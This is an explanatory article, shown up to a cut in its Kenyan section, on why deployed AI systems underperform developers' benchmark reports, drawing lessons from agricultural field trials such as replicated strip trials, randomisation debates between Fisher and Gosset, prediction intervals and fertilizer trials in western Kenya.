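# Why deployed AI performs worse than developers report: lessons from agricultural field trials

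## Benchmarks, field results and how farm products came to be tested

AI developers publish test results with each system they release, but people who use the system often find that it performs worse than those results led them to expect. Agriculture has long had the same problem. A seed variety, a fertilizer or a tractor performs well in the seller's trials and less well for the farmer who buys it. Over more than a century, farmers, universities and governments have worked out ways to measure the difference and set up public bodies to check sellers' claims.

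AI evaluation is much younger, but its practitioners have begun to document similar differences. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), cites outside evaluators who found models doing worse in independent tests than in the developers' own. The report adds that even a technically valid high score does not always mean a system is useful in practice.

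### What an AI developer publishes, and what a buyer wants to know

The main evidence in a release announcement is a set of benchmark scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that came out in September 2026, has about forty rows of scores in nine tables, under headings such as coding, professional work and cybersecurity. The tables compare Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with four models from Anthropic and Google. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. Developers also publish some results in which a competitor scores higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released two months later, has a similar table that lists the new model at 51.4% on AutomationBench and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon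 at 53.9%.

The small print under these tables matters to buyers because the scores may come from settings or versions they won't use. OpenAI gives the best score each model reached at any effort setting, which controls how much computing the model uses on a task. It ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and it notes that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its instructions and tools differ. Anthropic reports scores at the highest effort setting unless it notes otherwise. Its cybersecurity scores for the new generation are from Claude Mythos 5.2, a version with looser safeguards that customers can get only through a verification program.

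Announcements also include accounts from customers who had early access to the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it cited a pilot at the payments company Stripe in which the model made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. This is closer than a benchmark score to what a buyer wants to know, because it compares doing real work with and without the model. But the two-month figure is an estimate, and Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

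The head of an accounts office who is considering an AI tool wants to know how much more her staff will get done with their existing invoices and software, after accounting for the price of the tool and the time spent checking its output. Most widely used benchmarks don't measure this. Stanford HAI points out that they test systems with no person involved, while in many workplaces people steer the system and fit its output into their own work.

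Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, suggest how benchmark scores and users' experience can differ. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that early testers ran into unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries, despite the model's record benchmark scores. Testers also praised it for finding problems that other models had missed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them. Because these impressions come without counts, a buyer cannot tell from them how large the shortfall was or whether any of it remained after the late changes.

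### Reported result, field result and gap

The *reported result* is the performance a developer or seller publishes for its own product. The *field result* is the product's measured performance where ordinary users work, under their usual conditions. The *gap* is the reported result minus the field result, in the same unit. If a seller reports 12 extra bushels an acre and farmers get 7, the gap is 5 bushels an acre. If farmers get 14, the gap is −2 because the product did better than the seller reported.

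The definition is not an accusation. Utah State University Extension's *On-Farm Research Guide*, which advises growers on testing products themselves, cautions against assuming that commercial research is untrustworthy or that university research is trustworthy. Trustworthiness depends on whether the researchers explained their methods, repeated the test in several places or seasons, and got results others could reproduce.

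Two success rates are in the same unit only if they measure performance on the same tasks. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a benchmark of simulated manipulation, but at only 12% of household tasks. The 77-point gap combines the effect of a messier setting with the effect of harder tasks.

The word "performance" can also mislead, because it can mean a level or a gain. The *level* is how much a field or a worker produces, and the *gain* is how much more they produce with the product than without it. Measuring a gain requires a *control*, which on a farm is an untreated strip of the field and in an office is the same kind of work done without the tool.

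Suppose a company sells a microbe that helps maize take up nutrients, and suppose the yields, in bushels per acre, come out like this:

| | Without the product | With the product | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's trial plot | 180 | 190 | 10 |
| Farmer's field | 140 | 150 | 10 |
| Gap (plot minus field) | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A farmer who reads "190 bushels" in the brochure and harvests 150 may feel cheated of 40 bushels, even though the product added 10 bushels both on the trial plot and on the farm. The farm would have yielded 40 bushels less than the plot without the product too, perhaps because of poorer soil or late planting. The choice of unit can also change the result. In percentages, the product added 5.6% on the plot and 7.1% on the farm, which makes the gap slightly negative.

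Agronomists draw the same distinction. Saito, Six and colleagues (2021), in *Agronomic gain*, define the yield gain from an improved practice as the yield under that practice minus the yield under farmers' current practice, with the same crop variety. They cite one rice study in which farmers with lower yields gained somewhat more from better nutrient management, and another, from India, in which low-yielding farmers gained more income from it than high-yielding ones. Farmers with low yields can therefore have high gains. Saito and colleagues also warn against relying on the average gain alone, because it can be positive when fewer than half of the farmers benefit. If four farmers in ten gain 10 bushels and the other six gain nothing, the average gain is 4 bushels, although no farmer gained that amount.

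A benchmark score alone doesn't show how much an office would gain from using a model. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench describes how the model did on the benchmark's tasks, with no control to show how an office already handles such work. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like a gain, and the older model is a sensible control for an office that already uses it. For an office that uses no AI, the right control is its own staff working as they do now, which the table doesn't include. Staff may save a lot of time with a model that fails half its tasks if they can spot the failures quickly, but they may save little with a much higher-scoring model if they have to recheck everything.

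### How public farm testing arose in the United States

The Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, the first in the United States, opened in 1875 on a proposal by Samuel Johnson. An *experiment station* is a publicly funded farm-research site, usually run by a university. According to the station, its staff began by analysing feeds and fertilizers to protect consumers. A laboratory can measure the nitrogen in a sack of fertilizer, which a farmer cannot judge by looking at it.

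A national system took another twelve years. LSU AgCenter's *History of the Hatch Act of 1887* traces it to Seaman A. Knapp, a professor at Iowa State College, who drafted a bill for a federally funded station in every state. Congress revised the bill several times before the House agriculture committee, under William H. Hatch of Missouri, took it up. President Grover Cleveland signed the bill on 2 March 1887, and each state received $15,000 a year.

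The law, which Mississippi State University Extension's *Hatch Act of 1887* reproduces in full, required the stations to "conduct original researches or verify experiments" on subjects ranging from animal diseases to butter and cheese. These subjects included the chemical composition of manures, "natural or artificial", and their comparative effects on different crops, so the stations' work covered manufactured fertilizer as well as dung. Congress also told the stations to take account of the varying conditions of the states. They had to publish a bulletin at least every three months and send it to every newspaper in their state and, as far as money allowed, to any farmer who asked.

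Bulletins reached only the people who read them. In the Smith-Lever Act of 8 May 1914, the U.S. Congress (1914) funded a more direct method, "instruction and practical demonstrations" for people who did not attend the agricultural colleges. Each state got $10,000 a year, plus a share of a larger fund that was to grow to $4.1 million a year. To draw on the larger fund, a state had to match its share with money from its legislature, counties, local authorities or private contributors.

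This money supported the *extension services*, the public advisers who test farm practices locally and share research findings with farmers. The act provides for demonstrations and does not mention tests, but extension staff now do both. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Types of On-Farm Demonstrations* describes methods ranging from showing a new practice on a single field to replicated trials, in which treated and untreated strips alternate across a farmer's land. Some states added their own checks, such as Nebraska's tractor tests. Growers also run trials themselves because, according to Utah State University Extension, researchers cannot study every product on every kind of field.

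### From the laboratory to ordinary use

A farm product usually passes through four settings: a laboratory or greenhouse, small plots on an experiment station, trials on working farms, and ordinary use, where farmers buy it and apply it as they see fit. Saito and colleagues instead divide the process into discovery, proof of concept, pilot and scaling, based less on where the work happens than on who is in charge. A trial that researchers design and manage is still proof of concept, even on a farmer's land. In the pilot stage, farmers help run the trial under the close supervision of scientists and extension workers.

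AI evidence fits on the same scale, by analogy:

| Farm setting | Who does the work | Nearest AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or greenhouse | Researchers, with samples or single plants | A benchmark of short questions with known answers |
| Station plot | Researchers, with a whole crop on well-kept land | A benchmark of realistic tasks, such as business workflows |
| On-farm trial | A farmer, with researchers or advisers at hand | A developer's pilot with a chosen customer |
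| Ordinary use | Farmers on their own | A workplace rollout |

The comparison with farm trials fits the pilot least well. Stripe's result came from a real codebase, so it is more like a result from a working farm than one from a research station. But a good on-farm trial has a control, and the Stripe story has only an estimate in its place. It is closer to the simplest kind of demonstration that Oklahoma State University Extension describes, in which a farmer uses a new practice on a whole field and visitors come to see how it went. Such a demonstration can show that the practice works locally and how to carry it out, but not how much it added, because the neighbouring field may differ in soil, rainfall or planting date.

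Later tests in the sequence are more realistic but usually less precise. On plots, researchers can weigh the crop and measure the water. Once a practice has spread, as Saito and colleagues explain, they depend on farm records and on what households remember, and interview data are often unreliable. Farmers adopt part of a package and alter the rest, and a wet or dry year can hide the practice's effect. Employers who introduce an AI tool are likely to have similar trouble measuring its effect, since staff take it up unevenly and few offices record results as exactly as a benchmark's grading code does.

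Trials outside the research station can still be precise, though they take more resources. Saito and colleagues describe a trial in northern Nigeria of RiceAdvice, a digital tool that gives rice growers fertilizer advice for their own fields. The researchers randomly assigned farmers to receive the advice or go without. Households that received only the advice had 7% higher yields and 10% higher profits than the control group, and on average they used no more fertilizer.

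### Where a gap can come from

A reported result can differ from a field result for four reasons: scoring, conditions, users and selective publication. Scoring is a problem when the test measures something other than what the user needs. A trial may record yield when the farmer needs profit, and a benchmark may pass work that a client would reject. Conditions differ when the research station has better soil than the farm, or when a developer runs its model with more computing power and different tools than the customer has.

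Results can also depend on the user. Saito and colleagues observe that a practice may work well for men with the time and resources to carry it out, but less well for women whose unpaid household work and limited say over hired labour leave them short of both. An AI tool may likewise do more for an experienced user than for a new one. Selective publication affects what buyers see, because sellers choose which trials and customers to show them. Anthropic described its early customer feedback on Fable 5 as a selection.

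Some products do as well in the field as their sellers report, and some do better, so the size of any gap has to be measured case by case. It can also vary among users of one product in the same week. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards passed requests they flagged as touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, and users in those sessions got effectively the full performance of the unrestricted model. But a biologist who bought the product for laboratory questions would have had most of them answered by the older model.

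## How a replicated strip trial tests a product claim

A farmer can measure a product's gain in the field by running a *replicated strip trial*. She lays treated and untreated strips side by side in her own field and repeats the comparison several times. She uses her own planter, sprayer and combine harvester, so conditions are close to ordinary use. The untreated strips are the control that a simple demonstration lacks. *A Framework for Visualization and Analysis of Agronomic Field Trials* (Laurent, Kyveryga and colleagues, 2019) lists nine American programmes of on-farm research, seven of which use such strips.

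### From the claim to the strips

Suppose a company sells a liquid additive for maize and claims that it adds 8 bushels an acre. The farmer needs a question she can answer from a harvest, such as whether spraying the additive at the label rate raises yield above what she gets now. Kyveryga, Mueller and Mueller (2018), in *On-Farm Replicated Strip Trials*, recommend comparing only a few treatments and writing a one- or two-page protocol that covers the treatments, a field map and the data to collect. They also recommend that the experimenter decide at the outset how large a risk of a false positive to accept.

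The control is usually the farmer's current practice. If she already sprays a fungicide and would mix the additive into the same tank, she should compare fungicide plus additive with fungicide alone. If the control strips got no spray, the difference in yield would include the fungicide's effect as well as the additive's. Everything else has to stay the same across the trial, so if aphids attack, she treats the whole field.

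The farmer's machinery largely determines how wide the strips are. Each strip should be wide enough for the combine to make a full pass within one treatment, and wider if spray could drift. Some trials leave an untreated buffer between strips. The strips normally run the full length of the field, mainly because of how combines measure yield.

She then groups neighbouring strips into *blocks*, each containing every treatment. With two treatments, a block is a pair of strips. (In an office, a block might be a batch of similar invoices.) Because she compares strips only within a block, it doesn't matter much if one end of the field has better soil than the other.

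Within each pair, she tosses a coin to decide which strip gets the additive. This *randomisation* protects her from features of the field she may not know about. Kyveryga and colleagues give the example of buried drainage pipes parallel to the strips. If the treated strips happened to follow the pipes, the drainage would look like an effect of the product.

The last choice is the number of *replicates*, or repetitions of the comparison. Kyveryga and colleagues recommend at least four, as does Iowa State University Extension's *Conducting On-Farm Trials* (2019). Six are better if the field has room. Repetition averages out some of the luck in where each strip falls and shows how much the difference varies from pair to pair. Grove (2006), in *On-Farm Field Research*, describes a farmer who finds an 8-bushel difference between two strips while the yield monitor's readings vary by as much as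 20 bushels during the harvest. The farmer can't tell from one pair whether the treatment caused the 8-bushel difference.

### Why half a field against the other half misleads

Treating one half of a field and leaving the other half alone is much less work than running a replicated strip trial. Nafziger (2014) points out in *Running On-Farm Strip Trials* that even a single strip would be enough if yields didn't vary across the field.

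Two halves of a field can yield differently even when they are treated the same. Suppose that, without any additive, the eastern half would yield 186 bushels an acre and the western half 174. A useless additive would appear to add 12 bushels if the farmer sprayed it on the east, and to reduce the yield by 12 if she sprayed it on the west. An additive that really adds 8 bushels would appear to add 20 or to reduce the yield by 4. The combine may record thousands of yield readings in each half, but this doesn't help, because they all belong to a single comparison. Marchant, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Establishing the precision and robustness of farmers' crop experiments*, had difficulty separating the effect of a treatment from trends and sudden changes in the land in split fields on British farms.

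Repeated strips can mislead too if their order is too regular. Grove helped to harvest a maize trial in western Kentucky in which strips with a product, "XYZ", alternated with strips without it. These were the yields in bushels an acre:

| Strip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ used? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
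| Yield | 226 | 221 | 195 | 172 | 204 | 192 | 189 | 178 | 132 | 116 |

In the planned pairs (strip 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on), XYZ yielded more all five times, by an average of 13 bushels. Grove then realised that he could just as well pair strip 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on, which made XYZ yield less by an average of 11 bushels. The soil above a dense layer became shallower from strip 1 to strip 10, and in the planned pairs XYZ always had the deeper soil. Yields fell by about 12 bushels per strip on average, which is enough to produce most of the apparent gain in one pairing and most of the apparent loss in the other. Grove concluded that they had "learned little after a lot of work". He would have randomised the order and turned the trial so that every strip crossed the whole range of soil depths.

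### Gosset's balanced strips and Fisher's random ones

A different regular order would have cancelled much of that slope. William Sealy Gosset, a Guinness brewery employee who published statistics as "Student", favoured the *half-drill strip*. The farmer fills half of a seed drill with variety A and half with variety B, then drives up the field and back. Because the drill turns at each end, the strips come out in the order A B B A A B B A. If yield falls by 12 bushels with every strip, A gains 12 from its position in one pair and loses 12 in the next, so the slope cancels.

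The method was popular with people who worked closely with farmers. Berry (2015), in *The resisted rise of randomisation in experimental design*, reports that T. B. Wood of Cambridge University began using it at a farmer-owned station in Norfolk in about 1912. The method remained in wide use for at least a decade after researchers began using random layouts. Berry argues that its supporters were protecting things they valued in a trial, including results that farmers could imitate.

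Ronald Fisher, the statistician at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, made the case for random layouts. He set out three principles of field experiments: replication, randomisation and "local control", which includes blocking. According to *A fresh look at the basic principles*, only the random assignment of treatments was new.

Fisher objected to balanced layouts because systematic layouts usually allow several ways to calculate the margin of error, which give very different answers and each depend on an assumption about how fertility varies. In the sloping field above, the average difference between A and B is right, but the individual pairs swing between +12 and −12. An analyst who works from the pairs will therefore think the result much less certain than it is. Another analyst might treat each set of four strips as one observation and calculate a far smaller error. With a random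 layout, the coin tosses justify the calculation, rather than an assumption about fertility.

Fisher and Gosset disagreed in public at the Royal Statistical Society in March 1936. Barbacki and Fisher (1936) tested half-drill strips using the yields of 1,500 short rows of wheat. They grouped the rows into imaginary strips and labelled them A B B A. The strips had no real difference in treatment, so any difference between the As and the Bs was error. Gosset died in 1937, and Senn (2004) reports that Fisher never convinced him of the value of randomising.

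Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026) revisited the question with the same kind of data in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*. They assigned five imaginary treatments to plots in a wheat field where every plot had received the same care. Any treatment effect they found would therefore be a false positive, which should happen about one time in twenty with a sound test at the 5% level. Random layouts came close to that rate. A fixed layout similar to Gosset's gave too many false positives, and one that repeated the same order in every block gave too few. Results were broadly similar for three other fields, in Germany, India and Burma.

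Piepho and colleagues recommend always randomising, but they allow some balance. They also tried choosing at random among 993 layouts in which every treatment had the same average position within its blocks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%, although precision in the wheat field was no better than with ordinary random blocks. Fisher once said that he too would draw again if he got a very regular pattern. A farmer with six pairs could likewise choose at random among the 20 layouts that put the additive on the left in three pairs and on the right in the other three, and then account for side in the analysis.

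Piepho and colleagues also quote the statistician Terry Speed, who judged that Gosset was right in practice because the gain in precision outweighed the loss of validity. This is reasonable for a brewer comparing barleys year after year, but a farmer checking a seller's claim has more reason to side with Fisher, because she needs to know how far off her one result could be.

### Harvest and yield-monitor errors

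Farmers can weigh the grain from each strip in a wagon, but many use the combine's yield monitor, which measures the flow of grain past a sensor and matches it to the combine's GPS position. Iowa State University Extension's *Best Management Practice for Spatial Layout of Field Trials* (2021) puts the average delay between cutting and sensing at about 13 seconds. Grain from different places also mixes inside the combine.

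The Iowa State team tested how plot length affects yield monitor readings. They gave a maize field a small dose of nitrogen, then added 150 pounds an acre to alternate plots between 12.5 and 400 feet long. In the 400-foot plots, the extra nitrogen raised yield by more than 30 bushels an acre. In the 12.5-foot plots, the monitor showed no difference, although aerial photographs showed that the crop without extra nitrogen was under stress. The difference became statistically significant at 100 feet and consistent at 200 feet.

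Some readings are unusable even in long strips. Kyveryga and colleagues remove readings from the ends of the field and from roughly the first 50 feet of each pass. Marchant and colleagues also discard readings from places where the combine changed speed abnormally or cut less than its full width. Kyveryga and colleagues want one combine to harvest the whole trial on one day. If that's impossible, the farmer should finish complete blocks each day, so that a change in the weather or the machine affects both treatments alike.

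This cleaning requires judgement. Marchant and colleagues adjusted some of their cut-offs by trial and error until the yield maps looked realistic. Someone who knows which strips had the product could unintentionally keep the readings that favour it, so it is safer to set the cleaning rules before looking at the treatments.

### Working out the result

Suppose the farmer has harvested six pairs of strips, and the treated strip beat its neighbour by 3, 8, −2, 6, 1 and 5 bushels an acre. She can work out the result in four steps:

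1. The differences add up to 21, so the average gain is 21/6 = 3.5 bushels.
2. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter around that average, is 3.62 bushels.
3. Dividing by the square root of the number of pairs gives the standard error of the average: 3.62/√6 = 1.48.
4. For six pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the average. That is 3.8 bushels, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 7.3.

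This is a *confidence interval*, the range of average effects compatible with the data. The claimed gain of 8 bushels lies outside this range, so the farmer can reject the claim for her field in that season.

She still doesn't know whether to buy the additive. Kyveryga and colleagues calculate the break-even gain by dividing a product's cost per acre by the price of a bushel. If the additive costs $22 an acre to buy and apply, and maize sells for $5 a bushel, she needs 22/5 = 4.4 extra bushels an acre to break even. At the average gain of 3.5 bushels, she would lose $4.50 an acre. But 4.4 is well inside the interval, whose ends correspond to a loss of $23.50 an acre and a profit of $14.50.

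The interval also includes zero, so the additive has no significant effect by the usual 5% standard. Many agronomists accept a 10% risk of a false positive instead. The matching 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 6.5 bushels, which excludes zero, so the same result becomes significant. Both intervals include the break-even point, so changing the standard doesn't make her decision easier.

More pairs would narrow the 95% interval, but she would need about 65 to exclude 4.4, assuming the average stayed at 3.5 and the differences remained as scattered. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. If the additive's true gain were 3.5 bushels, a six-pair trial with this much scatter would have a power of only about 50% at the 5% significance level.

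Real trials can be much noisier. Grove calculated the smallest difference that would count as significant with 90% confidence, assuming that maize yields under the same treatment have a standard deviation of 20 bushels. The difference has to be 47.7 bushels with three replicates, 33.3 with four, and 23.3 with six. Few products could make that much difference. Good pairing lowers these figures by removing the differences between parts of the field. Marchant and colleagues found that cereal trials with repeated strips could reach standard errors below 0.1 tonnes a hectare, or about 1.5 bushels of wheat an acre.

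An average gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the gain varied among replicates. Kyveryga and colleagues describe a fungicide trial with six replicates and an average gain of 3.1 bushels. If the fungicide did nothing, chance would still produce a difference that large 36% of the time. In another of their fungicide trials, the gain was smaller, at 2.3 bushels, but chance alone would produce a difference that large only 10% of the time.

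### Many farms instead of one

The seller might answer that 8 bushels was an average over many farms, and that this farm was unlucky. A trial in one field can't settle that, however many strips it has, so networks of farmers run the same trial in many places and pool the results.

Suppose there are *s* sites with *r* pairs of strips at each. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, of the average gain is:

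variance = (site variance)/*s* + (strip-pair variance)/(*s* × *r*)

The site variance measures how much the true gain differs from farm to farm, and the strip-pair variance measures the scatter between pairs on the same farm. Take a standard deviation of 5 bushels between sites and 6 between pairs, so that the variances are 25 and 36. Here are three ways to use twelve pairs:

| Sites | Pairs per site | Site term | Pair term | Standard error (bushels) |
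|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 25.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The pair term is the same in each row because the total number of pairs doesn't change. Only adding sites reduces the site term. A farmer with all twelve pairs in one field would calculate a standard error of 6/√12 = 1.7 from her data. That is correct for her field, but the standard error is about three times as large if someone presents her result as the average for the region.

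Placing one pair of strips on each farm gives the most precise average for a given number of pairs, but each farmer learns very little about her own land. The analyst also can't separate real differences between farms from random variation between strips. Trial networks usually repeat the comparison at least three times in each field.

With enough sites, a network can also look for the conditions in which a product works. Laurent and colleagues cite an analysis of 282 trials of a soybean fungicide in Iowa over five years, which found larger gains where more than 30.5 centimetres of rain had fallen between March and May. Kyveryga and colleagues used 27 Iowa trials to predict whether sowing soybeans more thickly would pay. They put the chance of a profit at 60% for fields planted after 20 May and 30% for fields planted earlier, so a single average for all 27 trials would have been a poor guide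 for both groups.

### What to expect in a new field

A farmer reading a network's report wants to know what will happen on her farm. Syring, Miguez and Niemi (2022) make the same point in *Valid predictions of random quantities in linear mixed models*, where a farmer deciding whether to adopt a livestock treatment is most interested in the uncertainty at the farm level.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect over all farms. Predicting the effect at one new site requires a *prediction interval*, the range within which that effect is likely to fall. The analyst calculates its width by adding the full variance between sites to the variance of the estimated average.

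Suppose the average gain across twelve farms with four pairs each is 5 bushels, with the same standard deviations as before. The variance of the average is 25/12 + 36/48 = 2.8, which gives a standard error of 1.7 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 8.3 bushels. The product clearly works on average. For a new farm, the variance is 25 + 2.8 = 27.8, and the prediction interval runs from −5.3 to 15.3 bushels. If gains follow a bell curve, about 17% of new farms would lose yield, and about 45% would gain less than the 4.4 bushels needed to break even.

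Adding farms narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 100 farms, the first would shrink to between 3.9 and 6.1 bushels, while the second would still run from −4.9 to 14.9 because the farms differ from one another.

Laurent, Miguez and colleagues (2020), in *Going beyond mean effect size*, calculated confidence and prediction intervals for 26 categories of trial run by the Iowa Soybean Association. The prediction intervals were between 2.2 and 12.1 times as wide as the confidence intervals. They recommend that networks always publish prediction intervals, so that farmers don't take a significant average as a near guarantee for their own land. They also urge caution when the estimated variance between trials is small, because with only a few trials it may be small by chance, which would make the prediction interval too narrow. The calculation assumes that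 the new farm resembles those in the network, which may not hold if the farmers who volunteer have better land or more time than their neighbours.

### What strip trials do badly

Strip trials often fail to detect small gains. Cho, Guinness and colleagues (2021) note in *Proposed Method for Statistical Analysis of On-Farm Single Strip Treatment Trials* that field-length strips have limited statistical power with only three or four replicates. Norman (2026) reports in *Prairie on-farm research programs refine strip-trial methods for clearer results* that Chris Forsythe, an agronomist with a Manitoba growers' network, estimates that about 80% of the network's trials show no difference.

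Farmers in the network told Norman that these results save them money. When trials found that a range of seeding rates produced similar numbers of surviving soybean plants, growers felt able to buy less seed. But *Plots Without Borders*, SaskOilseeds' description of a current research project in Saskatchewan, warns that a trial can find "no significant difference" even when the crop has responded to the treatment, which can misinform farmers. Whether a farmer can safely drop a product depends on the interval. An interval from −1 to 1 bushel rules out any gain worth paying for, while the additive's interval, −0.3 to 7.3, includes gains large enough to be profitable.

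Strips are also poorly suited to finding the best rate of an input, because each rate needs its own set of strips and a field has room for only a few sets. A long strip can also cross several soils, so a gain on one and a loss on another may offset each other in the strip's average.

Steve Shirtliffe of the University of Saskatchewan leads the current project, which is re-examining old trial data and testing new layouts. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to spray a fungicide, the team is trying strips that switch between treated and untreated segments within a single pass. In Britain, Marchant and colleagues found that varying the treatment along the direction of driving could halve the standard error. But the yield monitor limits how short the segments can be. SaskOilseeds puts the minimum for accurate detection at more than 100 metres, longer than the 200 feet (61 metres) that gave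 consistent results in Iowa.

Shirtliffe's group has developed a method for choosing a rate in which the machine gradually raises or lowers the rate as it crosses the field, so one pass covers a whole range. SaskCanola's *Using Modulated On-farm Response Surface Experiments (MORSE)* reports trials of this method on wheat and canola near Saskatoon from 2022 to 2024. It did as well as or better than randomised blocks at several sites, with no consistent loss of statistical power, but the team has not yet tested it at full commercial scale. Olds College's *On-Farm Precision Experimentation* (2024) describes a separate effort to find out whether checkerboard layouts designed by software are practical on Alberta farms.

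A gradual change in rate is a systematic layout, so Fisher's objection applies. Without random assignment, the margin of error depends on a statistical model of how yield varies across the field. Marchant and colleagues found that standard models of this kind substantially overstated the precision of British trials because they did not account for yields being more alike along the direction of driving than across it.

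## One gap taken apart: fertilizer trials in western Kenya

A trial can measure a product's gain correctly and still mislead farmers who weren't in it, because their soil may differ and they may weed less or lose more plants. *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much such differences mattered in fertilizer trials in Siaya County, western Kenya. Accounting for them shrank the soybean gain until it was no longer distinguishable from zero, but hardly changed the maize gain.

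### How the trials ran

Researchers from the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture designed the trials and ran them over three seasons with 336 farmers in 48 villages. On each farm they marked out six plots of 4.5 by 5 metres and assigned the treatments at random. The maize package combined mineral fertilizer with worm compost. The soybean package combined a phosphorus fertilizer with an *inoculant*, a coating of bacteria on the seed that helps the plant take nitrogen from the air. Plots without the package served as controls.

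An agronomist led the planting, fertilizing and harvesting, and the farmers prepared and weeded the land following the researchers' guidelines. A contact person in each village checked the plots every week. The researchers supplied nearly all the inputs, including pesticide if a farmer reported an outbreak.

At village meetings, people nominated half of the farmers, choosing those who wanted to take part and whom they considered good farmers. Agronomists often recruit this way. Laajaj and colleagues drew the other half at random from lists of every household in each village, and recorded how all the participants farmed the rest of their land.

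Both packages looked very profitable by the usual agronomic measure, the *value-cost ratio*, which is the value of the extra crop divided by the cost of the package. At a ratio of 1, the farmer just recovers what she spent on inputs. The ratio averaged 3.9 for maize and 12.5 for soybean.

### Five differences between a trial and a farm

Agronomists who want to know what a fertilizer can do often correct for plants that died of other causes. They multiply the yield by the expected number of plants and divide it by the number still standing. If a third of the plants are missing, this raises the yield by half. In the Kenyan trials, 33% of soybean plants and 15% of maize plants were missing on average. The usual calculation also leaves out plots with no harvest, which were about one in nine maize plots and one in eight soybean plots. Farmers have paid for the seed and fertilizer on those plots,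 so their average yield has to include them. Counting all the failures lowered average yields by 52% for soybean and 30% for maize.

Farmers also manage trial plots more carefully than their other land. This can raise the measured benefit of fertilizer even when the treated and control plots get the same care, because fertilizer can do more for a crop that isn't competing with weeds. The agronomist and the contact person scored weeds, land preparation and *Striga*, a parasitic weed, on the trial plots and on the same farmer's land next to them. The trial plots did better on every measure. *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture* (Laajaj and Macours, 2024), a follow-up study of the same farmers, reports that the whole trial area was only 1.3% of the land a typical participant cultivated, so she might not be able to take the same care over all of her land.

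The farmers chose which parcel to use for the trial. Compared with their other parcels, the ones they chose were more likely to be of low quality and to have *Striga*. They were also closer to home and more likely to have received fertilizer the season before.

The choice of farmers mattered less than the researchers had expected. Laajaj and Macours placed 62% of the nominated farmers in the upper half for skill, compared with 38% of those drawn at random. But skill and wealth had little further effect on the gain after Laajaj and colleagues allowed for management and soil. They suggest this may be because the researchers controlled so much of the work.

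Farmers can also drop out of a trial that lasts several seasons. Laajaj and colleagues report that 67% of maize farmers and 59% of soybean farmers missed at least one season, and that these farmers had smaller gains than those who stayed. Counting only the farmers who completed all three seasons would have overstated the gain by 28% for maize and 64% for soybean.

The researchers estimated the missing harvests of the farmers who left so that those farmers could stay in the average. Suppose the farmers who stayed harvested 200 kilograms a hectare less in the third season than they had averaged in the first two. For each farmer who left, the researchers would then subtract 200 kilograms from that farmer's own average for the first two seasons.

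The dropout rate is uncertain. Laajaj and Macours give participation rates of 91%, 84% and 90% for the three seasons, so at most 35% of farmers could have missed at least one season. The two papers must be counting participation differently.

Other researchers' trials have similar features. Laajaj and colleagues reviewed 16 papers from 2018 that reported on-farm trials in low- and middle-income countries. Few selected farmers at random, and almost half left some plots out of the analysis. Several lost farmers after the first season, but none corrected for the loss.

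### Predicting the gain under ordinary conditions

The obvious check would be to ask randomly chosen farmers to use the package in their own way and measure the result. Laajaj and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work, because a plot becomes part of an experiment as soon as a researcher asks a farmer to grow something on it. She may choose the plot differently and look after it better. They therefore used the variation within the trials to estimate how the gain depended on conditions:

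gain = *a* + *b* × management + *c* × soil and plot + *d* × farmer

Each term stands for several measurements, such as weed scores or soil acidity. The researchers estimated *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the trial plots. They then replaced the trial conditions with ordinary ones, one group at a time, and recalculated the gain.

Suppose that weed control scores 0.8 out of 1 on trial plots and 0.5 on farmers' other land, and that each extra 0.1 adds 20 kilograms a hectare to the gain from fertilizer. The predicted gain is then 60 kilograms a hectare lower on the other land than on the trial plots. A condition such as weed control changes the prediction only if it affects the gain and differs between the trial and ordinary farming.

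The estimate for ordinary conditions had to represent the whole village. An average village had 85 households. The five nominated farmers represented only their own households, and the randomly chosen farmers represented the other 80, so their results got about 94% of the weight. If all the participants had been nominees, the researchers would have had no measurements of typical farmers.

### Why the two crops diverged

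The value-cost ratios changed as follows:

| Calculation | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Usual agronomic calculation | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Counting failed plants and plots | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Also adjusting for management, soil and farmer | 4.2 | 0.6 |

Counting the failures halved the soybean ratio because plants died at similar rates with and without the package. If treated and control yields both fall by half, the difference between them also falls by half.

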